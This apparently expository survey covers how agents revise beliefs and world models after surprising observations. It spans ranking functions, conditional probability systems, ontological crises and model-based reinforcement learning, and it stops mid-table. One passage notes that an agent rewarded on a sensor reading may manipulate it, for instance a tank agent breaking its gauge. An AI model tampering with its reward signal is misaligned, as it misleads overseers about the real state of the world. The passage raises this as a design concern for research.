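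In generalized update, an explanation consists of an initial condition w, an event e and an outcome v. Its rank is

κ(w) + κ(e | w) + κ(v | w, e),

which adds the implausibility of the initial condition, of the event in that condition, and of the outcome given both. The agent considers every explanation that leads to what it observed, keeps those with the lowest rank, and believes whatever is true in all their outcomes.

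Boutilier illustrates this with a woman who believes she left her book on the patio (rank 0), though it may be inside (rank 1). She then sees that the grass is wet. Either rain (rank 1) or the sprinkler (rank 2) would wet the grass, but only rain would wet a book on the patio. These effects are certain, so the outcomes add nothing to the ranks.

| Explanation | Rank of the book's location | Rank of the event | Total | The book is now |
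|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, book on the patio | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wet |
| Sprinkler, book on the patio | 0 | 2 | 2 | Dry |
| Rain, book inside | 1 | 1 | 2 | Dry |
| Sprinkler, book inside | 1 | 2 | 3 | Dry |

She concludes that it rained and that her book is wet. If she also learns that the book is dry, two explanations tie at rank 2, and she no longer knows where the book is. If the sprinkler had rank 3 instead of 2, she would conclude that the book had been inside all along. She would then expect to find her glasses inside too, because she believes she left them with the book.

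When an action can fail, its possible outcomes have their own ranks. In Boutilier's version of the litmus test, the agent believes that a beaker holds an acid or a base, but the litmus paper turns green. This happens if the test fails or if the beaker holds a third substance. The agent keeps its belief about the beaker if a failed test has the lower rank, and gives it up if a third substance has the lower rank.

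### Revision and update as special cases

Generalized update becomes AGM revision when the only possible event is that nothing happens, provided no world is completely ruled out. Then only the initial condition can explain an observation. In the basket example, the apple and the banana both start at rank 0, and learning that there is no banana leaves only the apple.

If the agent instead knows that somebody has just taken out any banana that was in the basket, both initial conditions lead at rank 0 to a basket without a banana, so the agent keeps both possibilities, as in an update.

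Boutilier describes Katsuno and Mendelzon's update as the special case of generalized update in which every world either has rank 0 or is impossible. This restriction isn't quite enough to make the two operators agree. Suppose an agent considers a world with an apple and a world with a banana, both at rank 0, and gives the removal of a fruit rank 1. If the agent then sees only that there is no banana, the apple world explains this at rank 0, while the banana world explains it at rank 1 because the banana must have been removed. Generalized update keeps only the apple world, while Katsuno and Mendelzon's operator keeps a successor for each world.

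To reproduce their operator, the agent has to choose the best explanation separately for each world, as Boutilier did earlier in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*. In his example, a database does not record whether an employee called Fred works in Purchasing or Finance, and Fred's salary then rises from $40,000 to $50,000. The most likely cause is an ordinary raise if he works in Purchasing, which leaves him at his old level, but a promotion if he works in Finance, which puts him one level higher. The updated database allows for both possibilities.

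### Mistaken actions and doubtful records

Other researchers added plausibility to the situation calculus, a logic of action in which a situation is an initial state together with all the actions since. In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, by Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, each situation permanently keeps its initial plausibility rank. The agent eliminates every situation that conflicts with what it senses, and believes what is true in all the most plausible situations left.

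In one example, an agent believes it is in room 1 with the light off. It is actually in room 2, and the lights are on in both rooms. When it senses a light, it concludes that the light in room 1 is on. Another sensor then shows that it isn't in room 1, so it concludes that it is in room 2 and no longer has a view about the light in room 1. Because each situation includes its history, the agent can tell a corrected mistake from a change in the world. Here, it knows that it was wrong about its location and did not move.

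Situations that the agent has eliminated never return. If two readings contradict each other, there may be no situations left, and the agent cannot recover. Delgrande and Levesque avoid this by raising the ranks of situations that conflict with new information instead of eliminating them. Their agent gives most weight to the latest information, so if it sees that a block isn't red and is then immediately told that it is, it will believe the block is red. They suggest separate ranks for sensing and hearsay if a designer wants sensing to prevail.

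Delgrande and Levesque also allow for an agent that carries out the wrong action by mistake. In their example, three switches are off, and an agent in bad light tries to flip the centre switch but flips the left one. At first it believes that the centre switch is on. When it senses that the left switch is on, it concludes that it flipped the wrong one.

Their standard rule gives any such mistake a higher rank, meaning it is less plausible, than every possibility the agent was already considering. The agent will blame a mistake only after every explanation without one has failed. A tank agent with this rule would conclude that an inlet is open before it concluded that a valve command had failed, even if commands fail every week. A designer can change how much a mistake adds to the rank.

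Hunter and Delgrande assign a rank to every action and observation in a history and usually add the ranks up. In the cookie example, a bite by Alice has rank 1, a bite by Eve has rank 3, and a false report from Trent has rank 9, so Bob blames Alice because that explanation has the lowest rank. If Trent were a known joker whose false reports had rank 1, Bob could not choose between blaming Alice and disbelieving Trent.

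### A second reading from the tank

After the first rise in pressure, the tank agent has two almost equally probable explanations, an open inlet and a refitted relief valve. To tell them apart, the agent shuts both the inlet and the relief valve, then opens the relief valve slightly. The pressure should now fall if the inlet was the cause and rise if somebody has refitted the valve, though the small opening limits how much pressure enters the tank. The gauge shows a second rise.

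The table shows the result as probabilities and as ranks. A rank is the number of tenfold drops from a probability of 1, rounded to the nearest whole number. The priors of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02 become ranks 0, 1 and 2. A probability of 0.01 adds 2 to a rank, and the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95 add nothing.

| Hypothesis | After first rise | Probability of second rise | After second rise | Rank after first rise | Rank after second rise |
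|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All is as believed | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 4 |
| The inlet was already open | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 |
| The refitted valve feeds the tank | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2 | 2 |

On both scales, the agent now concludes that somebody has refitted the valve. Repeating the original test would have left the probability of an open inlet at 36 per cent.

An agent with fixed laws could never reach this conclusion, because it gives the refit a prior probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood.

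Boutilier also treats the ranks of events and outcomes as fixed, and leaves revising them to later work. His agent can consider a refit only if the designer includes a fluent such as "the valve feeds the tank" and specifies what the valve does in each case. Shapiro and colleagues do the same for a phone call that may or may not wake a cat, adding a property such as "the ringer is loud enough". The agent can then revise what it believes an action does, but only in ways the designer foresaw.

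### Where the ranks come from

Boutilier argues that designers can rank events more easily than worlds. They usually have a description of what each event does, and can judge whether rain is more common than somebody turning on the sprinkler. Comparing two complete descriptions of a garden directly is harder.

Even if we judge that rain is more common than the sprinkler, we still have to choose whether to give the sprinkler rank 2 or 3, and in the book example this choice changes the conclusion. Hunter and Delgrande concede that the ranks have no obvious scale, and propose calculating them from probabilities. They write the probabilities of the alternatives at each step as fractions with a common denominator Q. An alternative with probability p ÷ Q gets rank Q − p, except the least probable one, which gets rank Q.

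They say that when steps are independent, the history with the lowest total rank is the most probable. This holds in their cookie example but not in general. Suppose the alternatives at one step have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and those at the next have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A history that combines 0.7 with 0.1 gets a total rank of 3 + 10 = 13, while one that combines 0.3 with 0.4 gets 10 + 6 = 16. The second history ranks as less plausible, although its probability is 0.12 and the first's is 0.07. Ranks based on logarithms, like those for the tank, avoid this error apart from rounding.

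*Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2018) replaces the numbers with a count of abnormalities. The designer lists what would be abnormal and gives each abnormality a priority. The agent prefers the situation with the fewest abnormalities of the highest priority, and uses the lower priorities to break ties.

In one example, a burnt-out bulb has a higher priority than a switch in the down position, so an agent that finds the light off concludes that the switch is down. When it flips the switch up and the light stays off, it realises that the bulb has burnt out. The count also keeps independent beliefs separate. Under an earlier method that derived ranks from "if … then" statements, an agent with two unrelated beliefs could lose one after finding the other false.

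Counting abnormalities is easier than choosing numbers, but it restricts what the designer can express. Two abnormalities are always less plausible than one of the same priority, and no number of low-priority abnormalities can outweigh one high-priority abnormality. If the designer of the tank agent gives a refit a higher priority than a false reading, the agent will attribute any number of rises to false readings rather than suspect a refit. Summing weights, as in the slippery cup example, avoids this because enough small exceptions outweigh a large one.

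Informative tests can also correct a bad prior. Suppose the tank agent had started with a probability of only 0.0002 for the refit, a hundredth of the original figure, and added the difference to "all is as believed". After both rises, it would assign 0.20 to its original beliefs, 0.42 to the open inlet and 0.38 to the refit. These are almost the same probabilities that the original agent had after one rise. Another rise in the same test would bring the refit to 0.98, so the agent would need about one extra test to overcome the hundredfold error in its prior.

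### How people judge explanations

Designers often have to set ranks by judgement, so it matters how people judge explanations. In *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015) describe an earlier study in which they told participants that people die if a viper bites them, and that a viper had bitten somebody who did not die. Participants more often proposed an explanation, such as an antidote or heavy clothing, than a small edit, such as "viper bites are not always deadly" or "the viper did not bite this person". They also preferred the explanations when they could compare all four answers.

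The 2015 paper tests whether people give up more beliefs than they need to. Participants read, for example, that David put a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsed and a vase broke. They then learned that one of these events had not happened, and judged whether the others had. In an experiment with 20 people, they accepted the other two events 80 per cent of the time when the last event in the chain had not happened, but only 18 per cent of the time when the first had not. When the three events were unrelated, they accepted the remaining two 94 per cent of the time.

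An agent following minimal change would still believe that the shelf collapsed, because nothing contradicts that belief. An agent that weighs explanations has some reason to doubt the collapse once the apparent cause is ruled out. But participants may have doubted it too much, since the description reported the collapse directly and shelves can collapse for other reasons.

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 60 participants each. The researchers classed 83, 86 and 67 per cent of the revisions as non-minimal. In the first experiment, a non-minimal revision changed a general rule, such as "people who are worried find it hard to concentrate", instead of a fact about one person. The researchers acknowledge that a standard formal account of revision treats both changes as equally acceptable.

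Their third experiment is a clearer test because the researchers counted the changes. Participants made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest problems, where one was enough. But in the second and third experiments, the researchers supplied an explanation that cast doubt on a rule and said the explanation came from a trustworthy source. The results therefore show that people revise their other beliefs to fit an explanation they are given, but are weaker evidence of what people would do without one.

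People prefer to have explanations, but they can be bad at ranking them. In the 2005 paper *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies*, participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone, although two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone. Ranking functions rule out this error, but a designer who judges each explanation by how satisfying it seems may still give a detailed story too low a rank, treating it as more plausible than it is.

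*Cognitive changes from explanations* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2013) reports that people revise inconsistent statements faster when they already have an explanation in mind. In five studies reported in *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012), people who had explained an inconsistency then found inconsistencies harder to detect.

### Close rivals and missing explanations

The most plausible explanation can still be improbable. After the first rise, the open inlet was only two percentage points more probable than the next explanation, and there was a 59 per cent chance that it was not the cause. An agent that uses ranks misses this uncertainty and simply believes that the inlet was open, because 0.04 rounds to rank 1 and 0.02 to rank 2. If the designer had rounded both to rank 1, the agent would have had no view about which was the cause. This matters because the two explanations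 call for opposite actions on the relief valve.

The leading explanation can also depend on how the designer divides the possibilities. Suppose the designer replaces "the inlet was already open" with two equally probable cases, one in which the inlet can still shut and one in which it is stuck open. After the first rise, each has a probability of 0.21, so the refit now leads with 0.39. The agent's evidence and its total probability for an open inlet are unchanged.

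The original list left out the possibility of a stuck inlet, on the assumption that the inlet would shut when the agent closed it. If the inlet is stuck, pressure keeps entering the tank, and a second rise is very likely when the relief valve is only slightly open. If the probability of that rise given a stuck inlet is 0.95, the probability of a stuck inlet becomes 34 per cent and that of the refit 65 per cent. The earlier figure of 98 per cent meant only that the refit was much more probable than the two alternatives on the list.

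Before the test, the agent gave a second rise a probability of 0.38, mostly because of the refit hypothesis, so the reading is not very surprising and does not reveal that an explanation is missing. The agent would know something was missing if no listed explanation allowed the second rise. To discover the omission here, it would need other evidence, such as a sensor that shows whether the inlet has actually shut.

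## Outcomes that no model under consideration allows

Suppose the tank agent trusts its gauge completely and, after the first rise, considers only one explanation, that the inlet was open. It shuts the inlet, opens the relief valve slightly and sees the pressure rise again. Its one explanation does not allow this, so Bayes' rule is undefined and gives the agent no new beliefs. The agent still has to decide what to do about the valve.

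### Beliefs in reserve

Halpern and colleagues deal with this by giving the agent a conditional probability system over structural causal models. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over models. A conditional probability system contains a separate distribution for every non-empty set of models, which gives the agent's beliefs if it learns that the true model is in that set. If P(B | A) is the probability of B once the agent has learned A, the system has to meet two conditions:

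- P(A | A) = 1, so the agent treats whatever it has learned as certain.
- If B is part of A and C is part of B, then P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A).

When P(B | A) is above zero, dividing both sides of the second equation by P(B | A) gives the usual definition of conditional probability. When P(B | A) is zero, P(C | A) is zero too, and the equation holds for any value of P(C | B). The agent can therefore have definite beliefs about what follows if B is true, even when it is certain that B is false.

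An observation in this account consists of an intervention and the values that the agent then sees. The agent responds in three steps:

1. It rules out every model under which this result could not have followed the intervention.
2. It takes the distribution that its system contains for the set of remaining models.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to that distribution.

If the agent's current beliefs give any probability to the remaining models, the result is the same as applying Bayes' rule to those beliefs. Otherwise, the second step replaces its beliefs entirely. Suppose that, once the tank agent has ruled out an open inlet, its system gives 0.6 to a refitted valve and 0.4 to a leak from a neighbouring pipe. If a second rise has a probability of 0.95 with a refitted valve and 0.5 with a leak, the products are 0.57 and 0.20. Dividing each by their sum gives the agent's new probabilities, 0.74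 for the refit and 0.26 for the leak.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022) prove in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* that such a system is equivalent to a ranked list of beliefs. The agent keeps the first belief until she observes something to which it gives probability zero. She then moves down the list to the first belief that allows the observation and updates it by Bayes' rule. In their example, an agent tossing a coin first believes that heads and tails each have probability 1/2. Her second belief is that the coin lands on an edge, with probability 7/8 for a thick edge and 1/8 for a thin one. Her third is that it lands on one of two marked spots. If she learns that it landed either on the thin edge or on a marked spot, she becomes certain that it was the thin edge, because her second belief allows this and comes before the third.

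### The cobra bounty and the sunrise ritual

The governor who paid for dead cobras goes through all three steps. Halpern and colleagues use variables for the bounty, hunting, breeding, the snake population and the governor's utility. In the governor's model, a bounty makes people hunt, and the population is 1 − hunting, where hunting is 1 if people hunt and 0 if they don't. In the true model, a bounty also makes people breed snakes, and the population is

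1 − hunting + 2 × breeding.

In both models, the governor's utility is minus twice the population, with a further 1 subtracted if he pays hunters.

| Action | Population he expects | Utility he expects | True population | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |
| Pay nothing | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

He expects −1 from the bounty and −2 without it, so he pays. The population then rises to 2, which is impossible under his model, so he abandons the model and adopts the beliefs that his system contains for this case. Halpern and colleagues stipulate that these beliefs give probability 1 to the true model. He then withdraws the bounty and has no reason to change his mind again. The population drops back to 1 at once because the model determines every variable afresh in each period, although real escaped snakes would not disappear so quickly.

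The governor discovers his mistake only because his preferred action reveals it. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. In the true model, the sun rises regardless, so performing the ritual never produces evidence against the tribe's belief. Skipping the ritual would reveal the mistake, but the tribe has never done so because it expects a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it. A tank agent that avoids its relief valve because of a false belief is in the same position.

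The agents in this account value an action at its expected utility now plus δ times the value of the best next action under their updated beliefs, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent may therefore choose an action with a lower immediate utility to learn from it. But it calculates the expectation using only the models it currently believes possible, so a tribe that is certain of its model expects to learn nothing from skipping the ritual.

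Halpern and colleagues put the value of the ritual at 9 ÷ (1 − δ) and the value of skipping it at 0. By their own formula, skipping one day is worth 9δ ÷ (1 − δ), because the tribe could resume the next morning. With δ = 0.9, skipping is worth 81 and the ritual 90. The tribe still performs the ritual, but it would lose only 9 by testing its belief, rather than the 90 implied by the published values.

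### When behaviour settles

The tribe is in what Halpern and colleagues call a steady state. Its action is the best one given its beliefs, and nothing it can observe after that action will change those beliefs, so it repeats the action indefinitely.

They prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if the world is deterministic and the agent's conditional probability system includes the true model, even if the agent initially gives that model a probability of zero. The agent's beliefs change only when an observation eliminates at least one model that it considered possible. Eliminated models never return, and there are finitely many models, so the beliefs eventually stop changing. The agent cannot run out of models, because no observation eliminates the true one. The proof also assumes that the agent breaks ties between equally good actions consistently.

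In a deterministic steady state, every model the agent still believes possible predicts the same result for its action. The agent therefore has nothing to learn from the action and must be choosing it for its immediate utility. When outcomes involve chance, an agent can keep choosing an action with a lower expected utility because it hopes to gain information that the action cannot in fact provide.

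The theorem guarantees that the agent's behaviour settles, but the behaviour may still be mistaken, as the sunrise ritual shows. The theorem also requires the true model to stay the same, so it doesn't cover a dynamics shift. In a deterministic world, when the tank agent opens the relief valve and sees the pressure fall, it eliminates the models in which the valve feeds the tank. If somebody then refits the valve so that it feeds the tank, one of these models becomes true, but the agent can't return to it. Unless the designer foresaw a refit and included a variable for it, the agent may have no models left, and the system then has no beliefs for it to adopt.

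When outcomes depend on chance, an agent's behaviour may never settle. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses right or left and either wins or loses. It considers two models, both of which are wrong.

| Model | Chance of winning with right | Chance of winning with left |
|---|---|---|
| Right is better | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Left is better | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The truth | 0.5 | 0.5 |

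An agent that thinks right is better chooses right and wins half the time, as the model "left is better" predicts. Ten wins and ten losses make "right is better" about 18 times less probable relative to "left is better", so the agent soon switches to left. It wins half the time there too, as "right is better" predicts, so it eventually switches back, and it keeps alternating forever. Both models allow wins and losses, so no outcome rules out both, and the agent never turns to its reserve beliefs, even if they include the truth.

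The switching does no harm in this example because both actions bring the same reward. It may also follow a regular pattern. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that an agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on the models that best fit the mix of actions it has taken so far. The proportions of this mix can settle even if the agent never stops switching. Here, whichever action the agent has taken more often looks worse, so it should end up choosing each about half the time. In some of their other examples, the proportions never settle.

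*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists problems that can arise when the true environment is not among an agent's hypotheses. These include endless oscillation and failure to identify the causal structure. An agent that is wrong about what its actions do can still predict almost as well as its best model. For example, if it starts with even odds on two models, its total surprisal will never exceed that of the better model by more than one bit.

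### Expecting the unforeseen

An agent that has had to abandon one model has reason to suspect that its next one is incomplete too. It can't assign a probability to a model it has never thought of, but it can estimate how likely it is to encounter something unforeseen. Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, developed a theory of such decisions, in which people assign a utility to consequences that they cannot imagine and that may not exist. Halpern and colleagues apply a similar idea to causal models. Their agent values an action a at

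VAL*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a),

where ξ(a) is the agent's probability that the action will have a result it cannot foresee, v* is its guess at the value of such a discovery, and V(a) is the expected value of the action and later choices if nothing unforeseen happens. The agent adjusts ξ after each observation.

Under the formula, an agent has a reason to explore even when it is certain which of its known models is true. This reason is weaker the better its familiar actions are. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 to the tribe and performing the ritual reduces its payoff by 1, so the tribe expects 9 if it performs the ritual and 0 if it doesn't. Let δ again be 0.9. Discovering the truth would be worth 100, because the tribe could then have a sunrise every day without the ritual. Even if the tribe guesses this value correctly, it will skip the ritual only if it thinks the chance of a surprise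 is at least 47 per cent. If the ritual reduced the payoff by 5, a 9 per cent chance would be enough.

Halpern and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent will seek novelty only when its familiar actions have low expected payoffs. This could be dangerous for the tank agent. If the tank is close to bursting and every familiar action looks bad, the formula makes untried actions more attractive just when a mistake could do the most damage. The formula also uses the same v* for every action, so an unforeseen result of closing a valve counts the same as an unforeseen result of venting the tank into an occupied building. Halpern and colleagues give no method for estimating v* or ξ.

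### Choosing the replacement beliefs

Halpern and colleagues describe the reserve beliefs as an analyst's model of how the agent behaves, not as beliefs the agent consciously holds. The formalism thus represents which beliefs an agent adopts after an inexplicable outcome, but does not determine which it should adopt. Its two conditions require only that the beliefs be coherent, so they can still be badly wrong.

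The governor could easily have adopted a different model. Suppose his reserve belief was that hunting makes the surviving snakes multiply, so that the population is 1 + hunting. This model also gives a population of 2 with a bounty and 1 without, so he withdraws the bounty and reaches a steady state. Suppose he could then send soldiers to hunt the snakes, at the same cost as the bounty. In the true model, nobody would breed snakes for the soldiers to kill, so the population would fall to 0 and his utility would be −1. But he expects a population of 2 and a utility of −5, so he never sends them and never finds out that he is wrong.

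An agent would not need reserve beliefs if it gave every possible model some probability from the start, but there are too many models for this to be practical. A yes-or-no variable with four yes-or-no causes has 65,536 possible equations. Even a complete list of models over the known variables omits any model with an additional variable, such as breeding. A human expert may be able to supply such a variable.

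*Modeling the change of paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) proposes a rule for choosing the replacement. The agent has a prior over several possible beliefs. When it observes something it had given a probability at or below some threshold, it selects the belief with the highest product of prior and likelihood. Dominiak and colleagues apply this rule to their coin, with priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the three beliefs. The report that the coin landed on the thin edge or a marked spot has a probability of 1/8 under the second belief and 1 under the third, so the products are 1/24 and 1/6. The agent therefore selects the third belief and concludes that the coin landed on a marked spot, whereas with the ranked list it concluded that the coin landed on the thin edge. Ortoleva's rule accounts for how well each belief predicted the observation, but the designer still has to choose the prior over beliefs.

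Requiring agents to change their beliefs as little as possible provides little more guidance. Dominiak and colleagues report that any conditional probability system can be represented as a rule that picks the beliefs closest to the original ones. An agent could therefore adopt almost any coherent replacement and call it the smallest change by choosing a suitable measure of distance.

A more specific proposal is reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities keeps the ratios between its old probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate it with a filmgoer who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French. Under this rule, she should still think so after realising that the film might be a drama. They argue that rationality does not generally require the rule, because new possibilities can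 change how likely the old ones are relative to one another. If the tank agent thinks a faulty pump is twice as likely as a faulty valve, and then realises that contractors may have been working on the valves, it should probably not keep the ratio at two to one.

The rule also helps little after an inexplicable outcome, which eliminates every model the agent believed in and so leaves no ratios to keep. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that we need an account of how an agent should revise its set of possibilities before we can have a rule for assigning probabilities to them. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, says that epistemologists who study degrees of belief have no satisfactory account of such changes.

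People seem to treat partial and complete changes differently. In the experiments reported in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024), participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their whole view of the old situation. This seems sensible, but an agent that does the same must first work out which kind of change has occurred.

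### Goals that depend on the old model

Even a correct replacement model can leave an agent unable to pursue its goal, because the new model may lack the variables used to state that goal. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by including utility as a variable in every model. In practice, though, a designer may state the goal in terms of other variables.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms do not appear, it may predict the world better but no longer know which states to aim for.

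A designer could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which are the same under every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what designers want to happen in the world, and the agent may manipulate the signal. A tank agent whose goal is a low gauge reading could achieve it by breaking the gauge.

His solution is to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states, in which each action moves the agent between states with certain probabilities and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. The method needs two maps. The map φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and ψ does the reverse. The utility of a new state s′ is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

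U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U(s).

To find good maps, the agent checks how well each model can simulate the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict. It then chooses φ and ψ to minimise

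Σ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here T₀ and T₁ are the effects of an action in the old and new models, A₀ and A₁ are the sensor readings, D is the total KL divergence, and the sums run over all actions. (The published formula multiplies the sensor matrices in a way that their sizes do not allow, so this version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle cell with the old second and third cells, with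 a probability of about one half each. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, as one would hope.

This was an easy test because the agent's sensors already identify the right-hand end in both models. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. That is a reasonable translation, but a designer who wanted the agent to stand two steps from the left-hand end would have preferred the middle cell. We cannot tell from the structure of the two models which goal the designer had in mind.

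De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same. The search also found several local optima, and different optima could give the agent different goals. He doesn't specify how poor the best match must be before the agent should conclude that its old goal has no clear meaning in the new model.

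In the later paper *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when a translation is guaranteed to exist between two agents' models that make the same predictions about some observations but may use different hidden variables. They prove that a hidden variable in one model is certain to be a function of the hidden variables in the other if it meets two conditions: the observations are independent of one another given its value, and each observation alone determines its value. Without further assumptions, no weaker conditions give this guarantee. A version of the result also holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

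Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, and once an agent knows it, the detailed state of one part provides no further information about another. De Blanc's agent might therefore recover its goal after all, because a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the gas must also contain the information that fixes its temperature.

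The guarantee covers only observations on which the two models agree. After an inexplicable outcome, the old and new models disagree about at least that outcome, so a goal that depends on it may have no translation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes natural latents as a first answer to whether models that make identical predictions must have translatable variables.

A proof that a translation exists also does not show where the variable is. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an AI whose goal concerns the amount of diamond in the world. Its designers might know exactly what diamond is and still not know which part of the AI's model represents it. Retraining a learned world model after a surprise may rearrange its internal variables, so designers who have found the right one may have to look for it again.

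## How model-based reinforcement learners revise their world models

Most agents with a learned world model respond to a surprise by retraining the model, without first working out which belief was false. They collect new experience, adjust the model until it predicts that experience better, and plan again. The result depends heavily on which experience they learn from, because data collected before a change reflects how the environment used to work.

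### Acting, storing, fitting and planning

A model-based reinforcement learner repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action and observes the next state and the reward.
2. It stores this transition in a replay memory.
3. It draws a random sample of stored transitions and takes a gradient step, a small change to the world model's parameters that reduces the prediction error on the sample.
4. It uses the model to decide what to do next.

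Agents differ in the fourth step. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes agents that search the model for a good sequence of actions, such as MuZero, from agents that use it to generate imagined experience. DreamerV3, which several experiments below use, is of the second kind. It trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

The replay memory is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. An agent's latest transitions tend to resemble one another, and a neural network that trains only on them becomes less accurate on other transitions. Replaying older experience preserves that accuracy, but after the environment's dynamics change, it also keeps training the network to predict the old dynamics.

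Suppose the tank agent's memory contains 9,500 records of the relief valve opening and lowering the pressure by 2 bar. Somebody refits the valve, and the next 500 openings each raise the pressure by 2 bar. If nothing in the model's input distinguishes the two periods, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all 10,000 records, a fall of 1.8 bar. The agent therefore still predicts a fall after being wrong 500 times in a row. It will predict a rise only when the new records outnumber the old ones.

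A model that also takes recent history as input, as DreamerV3's does, could learn to tell the periods apart. But each gradient step changes whichever parameters reduce the error, and no step in the loop tests whether the gauge, the inlet or the valve was at fault.

### The local change adaptation tests

Van Seijen and colleagues designed a test of whether an agent can apply a small piece of new information everywhere it is relevant. They adapted the idea from neuroscience experiments on how people and animals plan. The agent first learns to move around an environment with two goals at opposite ends, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The researchers reduce the first reward to 1 and confine the agent to a small zone around that goal, so it sees only the local change. They then release it into the whole environment. An agent that plans well with an accurate model should head for the second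 goal at once, because everything it knew about the route there is still true.

Local change adaptation (LoCA) regret is the number of extra training steps an agent needs to adapt to a local change in its environment, weighted by how often it still fails. In a small grid world, an agent that planned thoroughly using a simple table of transitions had a regret of zero, even when it learned slowly. Q-learning, which learns the value of actions without a model, had a regret of 39,520 steps.

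Having a model did not ensure that an agent adapted quickly to the change. Agents that predicted five steps ahead learned a single task faster than agents that predicted one step, but their regret after the change was 34,770 steps, compared with 1,680 for the one-step agents. A five-step prediction depends on what the agent will do in between, so the model reflected the old policy as well as the environment. MuZero, then among the strongest game-playing systems, had a regret of at least 2,240 steps on a simple task of driving a cart up a hill, compared with 7,300 for a method without a model.

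Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, turned the test into a pass or fail. An agent passes if, while its training is still confined to the zone, its policy becomes nearly optimal from every starting point. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-link arm that had to reach one of two targets. Both failed, and they failed in different ways depending on what happened to the replay memory:

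- When the agents kept their old transitions, the model continued to overestimate the reduced reward.
- When the researchers emptied the memory at the change, the model learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) offers a compromise between the two. When a new transition arrives and its neighbourhood in the memory is full, the agent deletes the oldest transition from that neighbourhood instead of the oldest overall. A separate network, trained at the start, determines the neighbourhoods by estimating which states are only a few actions apart. With this memory, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both passed. With a large conventional memory, DreamerV2 had predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the target where the reward was now 1.

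Local forgetting is close to minimal change, since the agent gives up only records near the new evidence, and it shares the weakness of keeping other records that are also obsolete. If the tank agent first encounters the refitted valve at high pressure, it deletes its old valve records from high pressure and keeps those from low pressure, although the refit has made both obsolete. Because the method compares states and ignores actions, opening the valve repeatedly would also make the agent delete correct records of what the inlet does at that pressure.

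All these tests changed a reward but not the effects of actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that a change in those effects is harder for their method because it can alter which states are close together, so the agent would have to keep relearning its measure of distance.

### What to keep after a dynamics shift

Later experiments changed the dynamics themselves. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* compares three ways of responding to such a change, using DreamerV3 agents that control a simulated two-legged walker. The first agent continued training without other changes. The second kept its world model but only the newest 10,000 transitions in its memory. The third kept its memory but replaced the part of the model that predicts dynamics with an untrained one. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, over three runs.

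| Change and period | Continue training | Discard old data | Restart the dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
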